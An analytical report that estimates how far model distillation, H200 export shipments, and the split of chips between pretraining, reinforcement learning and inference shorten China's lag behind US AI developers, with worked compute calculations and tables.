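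Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on text that a stronger model has written. The accusations against Chinese companies concern this looser kind, since a paying customer normally receives a model's text but not its full probabilities. Helen Toner, the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as a way to make training data, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on the answers (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

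Distillation differs from copying a leader's methods because outputs contain the results of the leader's training but not the procedure. The follower therefore needs new outputs each time the leader improves, whereas a developer that learns a secret method can use it in every later model. Such a method may fit in one sentence, as Toner notes. Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of training, but it can't reproduce an entire model.

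### Why it saves compute

Finding good answers to hard problems takes far more compute than learning from them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one example in detail. DeepSeek started from its V3 base model and trained R1-Zero, a first version of its reasoning model R1, by trial and error. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a simple program rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The share of problems it solved on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

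A student can skip most of this search. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that text takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 100 H100s could do this in under six hours. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 5,000 times as much. That ratio greatly exaggerates the saving, because it leaves out the compute used to train the student model before distillation.

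Busbridge and colleagues divide the total compute for distillation into training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. When a Chinese developer queries an American model, the last two run on American chips, and the developer pays for them through fees. It in effect imports the results of computation that export controls prevent it from doing at home.

### How large the saving is

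Models trained on R1's outputs made large gains on reasoning tests, and the gains varied with the size of the model. MATH consists of competition math problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Model sizes count only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
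| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI infers that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. These estimates differ so much that neither test should be used alone. Epoch AI also classes these models as distilled in the strict sense, but Guo and colleagues describe training other models on the reasoning that R1 produced, which sounds more like the looser kind of distillation. If so, the gains didn't require access to the teacher's probabilities.

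The gains were also uneven. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared the distilled 32-billion-parameter model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 of the same size. The distilled model scored 70% against Qwen2.5's 16% on the AIME mathematics test, and 62% against 45% on the GPQA science test. It did slightly worse on a test of factual recall, with 27% against 28%, and also scored lower on two tests of following instructions, with 79% against 82% and 24% against 37%. An index that weights mathematics heavily would therefore overstate what distillation had added.

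The largest reasoning model in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The two models are the same size, so Olmo 3 used about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the effect of distillation, because the Olmo team also selected its data carefully and improved its training methods. Even the later 3.1 version, which had more reinforcement learning, beat Qwen3 32B on only seven of 16 benchmarks, so Epoch AI is too generous in describing Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size.

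OpenAI's smaller models also suggest that distillation can partly make up for having less compute. Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the smaller models do worse on knowledge, and fewer parameters don't translate directly into less training compute.

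The most careful experiments, by Busbridge and colleagues, concern the strict kind of distillation. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and measured how well the students predicted text. If a teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training until the student's compute reached a threshold, which was higher for larger students. Beyond it, ordinary training did at least as well, because the student had enough data to learn directly, without picking up the teacher's errors. If the developer also had to train the teacher, and used it for only one student, ordinary training was always the better use of compute.

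Distillation saves a follower compute because someone else has already trained the teacher model. The experiments don't show how much compute it saves a Chinese laboratory, because they didn't test reasoning or models close in size to the leading ones.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably lets a developer approach the leaders' broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. It calls this a weak guess. The reduction could be much larger for a narrow skill, such as competition mathematics.

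### What the saving is worth in months

A threefold saving has the same effect as three times the chips, so in the base case it shortens the lag by

12 × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 4.9 months

The last column gives the additional chips that would have the same effect for a country with 2 million H100e, China's approximate stock at the end of 2025.

| Compute saving | Reduction in lag | Equivalent extra chips |
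|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.1 months | 2 million H100e |
| 3× | 4.9 | 4 million |
| 6× (Olmo 3, upper bound) | 7.9 | 10 million |
| 10× | 10.2 | 18 million |

The 890,000 H200s allowed under the export cap would gain China 1.6 months, and a threefold saving in compute would gain it three times as much. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts China's lag by 6.5 months, which corresponds to a 4.3-fold saving. Saif Khan thinks the lag could almost double without distillation, which implies a saving of slightly less than fivefold. Neither figure was measured, but both are consistent with Epoch AI's "several times".

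Five months may well be too high. Epoch AI's evidence comes from comparing individual models, but the lag depends on all of a developer's research compute, most of which goes to experiments and other work outside the final runs. If distillation cut half of that total threefold and left the other half unchanged, the overall saving would be 1.5-fold, equivalent to 1.8 months. Good training data from a teacher model might also save experiments, so the true figure could be anywhere between 1.8 and five months.

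### Does distillation replace chips?

Distillation lets a developer reach a given capability with fewer chips, but it doesn't necessarily make additional chips less valuable. If distillation multiplies effective compute by three both before and after a shipment, doubling the chip stock still doubles effective compute and is still worth 3.1 months. The value of additional chips changes only if the multiplier depends on how many chips a developer has.

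A developer with more chips seems to get more out of distillation. Distillation needs a capable base model, and training one takes most of the time. The Olmo team spent about 47 of 56 days training its 32-billion-parameter base model, using up to 1,024 H100s, and only nine on the later stages, which include most of the training on reasoning examples. Larger student models also learn more from the same teacher. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 17 points higher on AIME than the one with 7 billion.

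Busbridge and colleagues also observed a "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher model past some point made the student model worse, because the student could no longer imitate the teacher well. If this holds for much larger models, a country that fell far behind in compute would benefit less and less from the leaders' best models.

Distillation also doesn't remove the need for large reinforcement learning runs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by Epoch AI, argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically requires a model to learn from its own trial and error. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. A teacher model's examples can give a student model a better starting point for such a run, which would let the same chips achieve more.

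A developer that relied entirely on imitation would be limited by its teacher model. Some student models surpassed their teachers in the Apple-led experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, but a follower can't learn from a model before the leader makes it available. If the follower then needed three months to collect outputs and train, it would trail by at least three months even with unlimited chips. Leaders can lengthen this delay by keeping their best models to themselves or selected customers. For a student model of fixed size, distillation also loses its advantage once the developer has enough compute for ordinary training.

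The effect on the value of chips is modest either way. If doubling a country's stock raises the saving from 3-fold to 3.3-fold, because its larger models learn more from their teachers, the doubling is worth 3.5 months instead of 3.1. If the saving instead falls to 2.5-fold, the doubling is worth 2.3 months. The first case seems somewhat more likely for China at present, because its leading labs are still building larger base models and an average lag of seven months leaves room for improvement before the teacher's release date becomes the limit.

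### Accusations and denials

In 2025, after the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

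In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

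China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reports. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. Guo and colleagues state that the base model behind DeepSeek's R1 learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately use OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining. They add that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. This statement covers pretraining, but the accusations mostly concern data that would be most useful in later stages of training.

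The accusers have interests of their own; Anthropic, for example, competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls. Still, several American developers and three agencies have reported the same pattern, and Toner considers the evidence for distillation strong. The evidence on how much distillation improved the Chinese models is much weaker. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Toner testified in April that it was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese developers stay close behind, though she spoke before the larger counts came out.

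The number of exchanges isn't enough to work out how much text they contain, because their length is unknown. Epoch AI uses Lambert's suggestion of around 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 100 billion tokens for the 10 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax. This is 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1, and Lambert thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's later training. At the same length, 200 million exchanges would be 2 trillion tokens, a third of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. The agencies report only billions, so either the average exchange is much shorter or they are counting something else.

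Analysts have also looked for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs by comparing which words and phrases each model overuses. Epoch AI mentions one such analysis, in which DeepSeek's models seemed to switch from resembling OpenAI's to resembling Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this analysis deserves, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

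### Tighter defences and the value of chips

The September advisory recommended that American developers improve their detection of distillation, change how their models respond to suspected cases, and share information with one another. Stricter checks also catch legitimate customers, however. Toner warns that some measures could make American companies less competitive or divert effort from countering other threats, such as the theft of model weights.

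People cited by The Business Times said that by November the tighter safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had made training data harder to obtain and contributed to delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. One of them said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. A follower that loses access to the best models can therefore still distill from others. If those models gave it a 1.5-fold saving instead of a threefold one, its lag would grow by 3.1 months. Losing all access would add 4.9 months. In both cases the lag would grow gradually, because the follower would keep the models and data it already has.

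To make up for a complete loss of access to leading models' outputs, a country would need three times as many chips, or 4 million H100e on top of a stock of 2 million. But this doesn't make each shipment worth three times as many months. If distillation's saving was the same at every level of compute, a doubling of compute is worth 3.1 months with or without access. Losing access lowers that value from 3.5 months to 3.1 if additional chips had made distillation more effective, and raises it from 2.3 months to 3.1 if they had made it less effective.

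Losing access to leading models' outputs could also slow the country's later progress, which would make chips more valuable. Better data have contributed a good deal to past efficiency gains, and those outputs are one source of better data. If the country's efficiency then doubled each year instead of tripling, a doubling of its compute would be worth 3.6 months of progress, and the H200s allowed under the cap would be worth 1.9 months instead of 1.6.

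## Using the new chips for inference and reinforcement learning

The estimates so far count chips by their arithmetic speed and assume that extra compute goes mainly into ordinary training, mostly pretraining. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and for running finished models. In both, the model generates large amounts of text, a task that depends more on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic speed. Extra compute also brings different returns in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A shipment can therefore be worth more or less than an estimate based on effective compute suggests, depending on how the buyer uses it.

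### How a reasoning model learns

Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model by repeating a cycle, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch.

Suppose the model solves a problem in four of 16 attempts and gets one point for each success. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 in the update and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though generating the attempts used chip time.

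Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, divide the chips into generators, which write the attempts, and trainers, which update the model. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. By that count, writing is only a quarter of the work. It can still take most of the time, because chips usually write text at a small fraction of their peak speed. If they reach 40% of peak when updating the model but only 5% when writing, the time per token is proportional to

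writing: 2 / 0.05 = 40, updating: 6 / 0.40 = 15

Writing then takes 73% of the chip time. The two percentages are only illustrative, but they show why reinforcement learning is mostly inference even though it counts as training.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a higher estimate for R1, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens, or 20% of the pretraining compute. The estimates concern different runs, but Epoch AI's is probably too high. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for China, and 100,000 hours at their full 16-bit speed would give only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

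### What a chip is worth for each use

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. An H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but read only 4.8 trillion bytes, or about 410 operations per byte. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token, so the chip would have to generate about 200 texts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Long texts make this harder because the chip must also store and read intermediate results for each one.

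When reading a prompt, a chip can process all the tokens together, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit, as it is in pretraining.

IFP uses this distinction to compare the H200 with Nvidia's newer B300. Matching the 8-bit speed of one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which together rent for 1.23 times as much and use 1.52 times as much power. In IFP's reference cluster, servers make up 71% of the cost, networking 19% and energy 10%. If networking costs rise with the number of servers, the H200 cluster costs

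0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

times as much, so a dollar spent on H200s buys about 70% as much training compute. Matching the B300's memory bandwidth takes only 1.67 H200 servers, and the same calculation gives a cost ratio of 1.08. For writing text, the two chips are therefore almost equally good value.

Nvidia claims that its Blackwell chips are 30 times better at inference than the H200. IFP attributes a factor of 2 to the use of 4-bit numbers, 3.5 to better networking and 2.5 to the Blackwell chip's higher price, which leaves an advantage of only 1.7 times. When replies can be slow, the networking factor rises to 6 and the advantage disappears. The advantage can reach 5 times when a large mixture-of-experts model has to answer users quickly and the H200s work in groups of eight. Reinforcement learning is probably closer to the slow case, since no user is waiting for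 the model's attempts at a task.

The H20 gains even more when chips are compared by memory bandwidth. Its arithmetic speed makes it worth only 0.15 H100e, but RAND says it has "deployment-optimized performance" that enables new reasoning capabilities. If its memory can transfer 4 trillion bytes a second, slightly less than the H200's, an H20 would generate 83% as much text as an H200 when memory is the limit. At IFP's price of $11,500, compared with a reported $27,000 for the H200, it would offer almost twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar but only about a third as much arithmetic.

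The nearly 1.5 million H20s that China has imported legally add only 224,000 H100e to its stock. But for generating text, they match about 1.2 million H200s, more than the 890,000 allowed under the export cap. Valuing these H20s at half a month of AI progress is reasonable if China needs the compute for pretraining, but too low if its laboratories mainly lack chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

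The Substrate forecast that China would acquire chips in 2026 equivalent to about 320,000 B300s for training (90% interval 150,000 to 600,000) or 670,000 for inference. Both figures describe the same chips, so they can't be added together. Relative to the best American chips, China's purchases count for about twice as much in inference as in training, so a ratio of American to Chinese compute based on arithmetic performance overstates the American advantage in inference.

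The forecast also assumed that legally imported H200s would provide about 60% of the total, but Beijing has allowed in far fewer. Without any H200s, the training figure would fall to about 128,000 B300-equivalents.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance improves with reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and set of problems, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

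share of possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the paper's best method. With that value, a run achieves 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. A developer at C_mid would benefit a good deal from tripling its compute, but would gain very little from a further tenfold increase.

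A better base model, longer answers and some changes in method raise the highest success rate that reinforcement learning can reach. In one set of experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters was on course to level off at a 61% success rate on new problems similar to those it had trained on. A larger model did better with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are therefore complements, and a laboratory that uses all its new chips for one of them gives up some of the benefit.

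The curves are less informative about very large runs. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which 100,000 H200s could match in about two and a half hours. The model also trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems. A developer with many more problems might not reach the plateau so soon.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns for larger models from charts OpenAI published. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for each answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

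To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses two older estimates of how inference substitutes for training. They imply that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth a thousandfold increase in inference, or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. A k-fold increase in reinforcement learning then has the same effect as multiplying pretraining by k^(1/3). Ten times as much reinforcement learning is equivalent to 2.15 times as much pretraining, which in the base case is worth

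12 × ln 2.15 / ln 15 ≈ 3.4 months

compared with 10 months for ten times the pretraining compute. Ord calls the comparison an educated guess. It relies on one mathematics test and on older studies, one of which concerned board games.

Poor returns to reinforcement learning didn't matter much at first, because it used so little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. By Ord's exchange rate, that increase yields 3.4 months of progress, while adding 9% to pretraining yields less than two weeks. This helps explain how o1 could improve so much on GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without much more training compute, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes.

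Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. Ord infers from a chart by xAI that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. In November 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it, and that one or two more jumps in reasoning ability might follow before further gains required large increases in total compute. By his exchange rate, the next chip is equally useful for reinforcement learning and pretraining when reinforcement learning uses a third as much compute as pretraining. Above that ratio, the chip is more useful for pretraining.

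Epoch AI reads the same OpenAI charts more hopefully. Performance rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, much as it does in pretraining, so further increases should keep helping. The two readings are compatible, since a straight line can have a shallow slope. Epoch AI also expected growth in the compute used for reasoning training to slow. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. Once reasoning training reaches the size of the largest training runs, however, it can grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year. Suitable problems may run out first, and the experiments needed to find good ones could use far more compute than the final run.

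The gains from reinforcement learning may also be narrow. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) trained two open models, one from Alibaba and one from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. After training, the models often solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that they had learned to favour some of their existing strategies over others. By contrast, on BoxNet, a reasoning task, the share of problems that Alibaba's model solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. An estimate based on mathematics scores could therefore exaggerate how many months of general progress reinforcement learning adds.

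These models were small, however, and frontier models have kept improving quickly. Denain and Barry's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. The best ECI score rose by 16 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the slowdown Ord expected had not appeared in the index. Leading developers publish too little about their training to show how much of that rise came from reinforcement learning, better data or larger base models.

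Reasoning models also increase the need for inference chips after training. Ord finds that most of the early gain came from letting models write much longer answers, about 30 times longer for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Generating those extra tokens takes compute every time somebody uses the model.

### Three uses for 100,000 H200s

The US government has licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each approved Chinese buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. That many chips would fill about 12,500 servers and draw 125 megawatts. Suppose a laboratory used all of its 50,000 H100e for 100 days to pretrain its latest model, for a total of 5 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). If it then received 100,000 H200s, they would add 10 million chip-days over the next 100 days.

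If the laboratory uses all the new chips for pretraining, it can make its next run three times as large, which again gains 4.9 months in the base case.

The value of the new chips for reinforcement learning depends on how much the laboratory has already done. If it had used 0.5 million chip-days on reinforcement learning, the new chips would multiply that amount by 21. This is equivalent to 2.8 times as much pretraining by Ord's exchange rate, or 4.5 months of progress. If it had used 5 million chip-days, as many as it used for pretraining, the new chips would only triple the amount, which is worth 1.6 months.

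| Use of the H200s | Little reinforcement learning so far | As much as pretraining so far |
|---|---|---|
| All for pretraining | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| All for reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Best mix | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| All for serving users | No direct gain | No direct gain |

The best mix for the laboratory that has done little reinforcement learning is about two-thirds of the new chips for pretraining and one-third for reinforcement learning, while the other laboratory should gain most from using them all for pretraining. These results are only as reliable as the exchange rate, and the 21-fold increase is the most doubtful, because the curves that Khatri and colleagues measured would flatten well before that point. A laboratory without enough new problems or a better base model might gain much less than 4.5 months.

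Serving users with the chips buys a large amount of text. Take a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek's R1, and assume that the H200s run at 5% of their peak 8-bit speed. Each chip can then write about 1,300 tokens a second:

0.05 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 1,300

All 100,000 chips together could generate about 12 trillion tokens a day, enough for 1.2 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. The real number would be lower because this estimate leaves out the compute used for processing prompts.

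ChinaTalk estimates from demand that China needs at least 558,000 H100e to run and train its models, with about 128,000 of them for training and research and the rest for inference. The H200s would therefore add almost a quarter to the minimum capacity for inference. This added capacity could improve China's next model only through extra revenue or user data, except that chips running AI systems that do research could speed up development directly.

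### Nvidia for training, Chinese chips for inference

Beijing reportedly prefers to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. Analysts cited by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* say this is meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China remains focused on self-sufficiency.

Reliability explains Beijing's choice better than the chips' specifications do. The specifications alone would suggest the opposite division, because the H200's lead over Huawei's Ascend 910C is larger in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed and so should be larger in inference than in training. But IFP reports that Huawei's software malfunctions easily and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. A fault can interrupt an entire training run, whereas in inference a company can send users' requests to another machine. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips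 and went back to Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reports that a growing number of Chinese laboratories are also trying domestic chips for earlier phases of training. Each H200 adds less to their progress the more these trials succeed.

Reserving the H200s for training makes a small shipment more valuable. If ChinaTalk's figure of 128,000 H100e covered all of China's training and research, 200,000 H200s would multiply that compute by 2.6 and gain the country 4.2 months. If half of China's 2 million H100e were already used for research, as assumed earlier, the gain would be only three and a half weeks. ChinaTalk's figure is a minimum, calculated for chips that are busy 80% of the time, so 4.2 months is almost certainly too high. The gain depends heavily on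 how much compute Chinese laboratories now use for research, which nobody outside them knows well.

Reinforcement learning could fit Beijing's policy particularly well, because Chinese chips could generate the attempts while H200s update the model. In the earlier illustration, generating attempts took 73% of the chip time, so an H200 used only for updates could process 3.7 times as many attempts.

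Combining chips from different makers would be difficult in practice. Khatri and colleagues found that small numerical differences between generators and trainers can disrupt learning, even when both run on Nvidia chips. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Using different makers' chips would probably make such differences harder to control.

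It would also take a lot of Chinese chips. If memory bandwidth determines how fast they generate text, keeping 10,000 H200s busy with updates would require about 40,000 Ascend 910Cs. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting, reported by Tom's Hardware, suggests that DeepSeek asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript.

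## When both countries keep adding compute

The H200s would be worth 1.6 months of AI progress to China when they arrive, but that number will change as both countries keep adding compute. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, if Huawei can make that many. DeepSeek would use the chips to serve users, and they would add about 80,000 H100e. The largest American site already has more than ten times as much compute.

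### Two growing stocks

Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's today. The leader's compute grows by a factor g_L each year and the follower's by g_F. Both use the same methods, whose efficiency grows by a factor a. The lag after t years is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now:

lag in months = 12 × [ln R + t × ln(g_L / g_F)] / ln(a × g_L)

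If both stocks grow at the same rate, ln(g_L / g_F) is zero and the lag stays constant, however many chips each side buys. The AI Futures Project in effect assumed equal growth when it expected each country's share of advanced chips to stay about the same through 2027.

If the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, the lag widens by the same number of months every year. With a ratio of 7.2 and the base case's fivefold annual growth for the leader, the lag starts at 8.7 months. If the follower's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the lag would reach 11.8 months after one year and 14.9 after two, although the follower's own models would keep improving.

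A single shipment adds a fixed amount of compute, so the follower gains fewer months from it when its existing stock is larger. The 890,000 H200s allowed under the cap increase a stock of 2 million H100e by 45%, but a stock of 4 million by only 22% and one of 8 million by 11%. In the base case, the gain therefore shrinks from 1.6 months to 0.9 when the stock doubles and to 0.5 when it doubles again.

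These figures assume that China's compute would grow fivefold a year without the shipment. If it grew only 1.9-fold a year and China's methods still improved threefold a year, the H200s would be worth 2.5 months at first, 1.4 months after China's compute doubled, and 0.7 months after it doubled again. Each doubling would take 13 months instead of five, so the gain would last longer.

### One shipment or sales every year

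Permission to buy chips every year can raise the growth rate of a country's compute stock as well as its size. The table shows the gain in months at G = 15 for a country that starts with 2 million H100e and would double its stock each year without imports. The first purchase is always 890,000 H200s.

| Purchases | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shipment | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
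| The same number every year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Twice as many each year | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Three times as many each year | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The gain from a fixed yearly quota eventually fades too, because the rest of the country's chip stock outgrows the purchases. If purchases double every year, they keep pace with the rest of the stock, and the gain levels off at 2.8 months. The gain keeps rising only if purchases grow faster than the country's other sources of chips. A government that wants to limit the long-run effect of its sales should therefore focus more on how fast a quota grows than on its initial size.

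The H200 cap works like a single shipment. CFR considered recurring sales of three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. If China would otherwise have 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, these sales would be worth 2.2 months of progress in 2026 and 2.7 months in 2027. Without the 2027 sales, the gain in 2027 would fall to 1.3 months.

CFR calculated that if four Chinese companies split the first three million chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as large as the biggest one operating in December 2025. Less than a year later, a data centre that size would have been only about two-thirds as large as the largest American one.

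Chinese companies would like to buy chips every year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million in total, mainly for inference.

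Most of these orders will go unfilled for now. One person told Reuters that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, and another said its partners might receive 5–10% of what they had requested. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that 700,000 should arrive by the end of 2027. Each card is slower than an H200, but even at H200 speed, 700,000 of them would add 8% to a stock of 8.8 million H100e, worth ten days of progress in the base case. The orders are better evidence of a shortage in China than of a coming increase in its compute.

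### How fast each side is growing

The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

The largest data centres have grown faster, with record capacity doubling every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). That growth may slow. In Epoch AI's list of planned sites, record capacity doubles every ten months, from 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, although companies may add to their plans or miss their dates.

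Projected spending suggests similar growth in American compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the five largest American cloud companies will invest $764 billion in 2026, about 76% more than in 2025. For their compute to grow 2.5-fold, each dollar would have to buy 1.4 times as much compute as it did in 2025.

The corresponding figure for four Chinese companies is $102 billion, but some analyses put its growth at over 80%. If so, CFR was wrong to expect Chinese spending to remain largely stagnant, and the American advantage in spending would stay at about 7.5 to 1 instead of rising to 9 to 1. The advantage in compute is larger, because Chinese companies pay more for the same amount. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that export controls had made their compute about 60% more expensive, which would turn a 7.5 to 1 advantage in spending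 into a 12 to 1 advantage in compute.

The lowest estimate of China's total compute growth comes from IFP, which expects a 1.9-fold rise, from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chips rented abroad account for 1.8 million of the increase, so the forecast depends on access that a US rule of November 2026 restricts.

The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur also estimate 1.9-fold growth for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Their forecast for 2030 implies that growth then slows to 1.4-fold a year. A Chinese official gave a much higher rate, 2.5-fold over the year to September 2026, in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

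The next table puts these rates into the formula, with methods that improve threefold a year on both sides.

| American growth | Chinese growth | Change in the lag each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.5× (Chinese official) | None |
| 2.5× | 1.9× (IFP; IDC for 2026) | +1.6 months |
| 2.5× | 1.4× (IDC, 2026–2030) | +3.4 |
| 5× (past trend in training runs) | 1.9× | +4.3 |
| 2.5× | 3× (hypothetical) | −1.1 |

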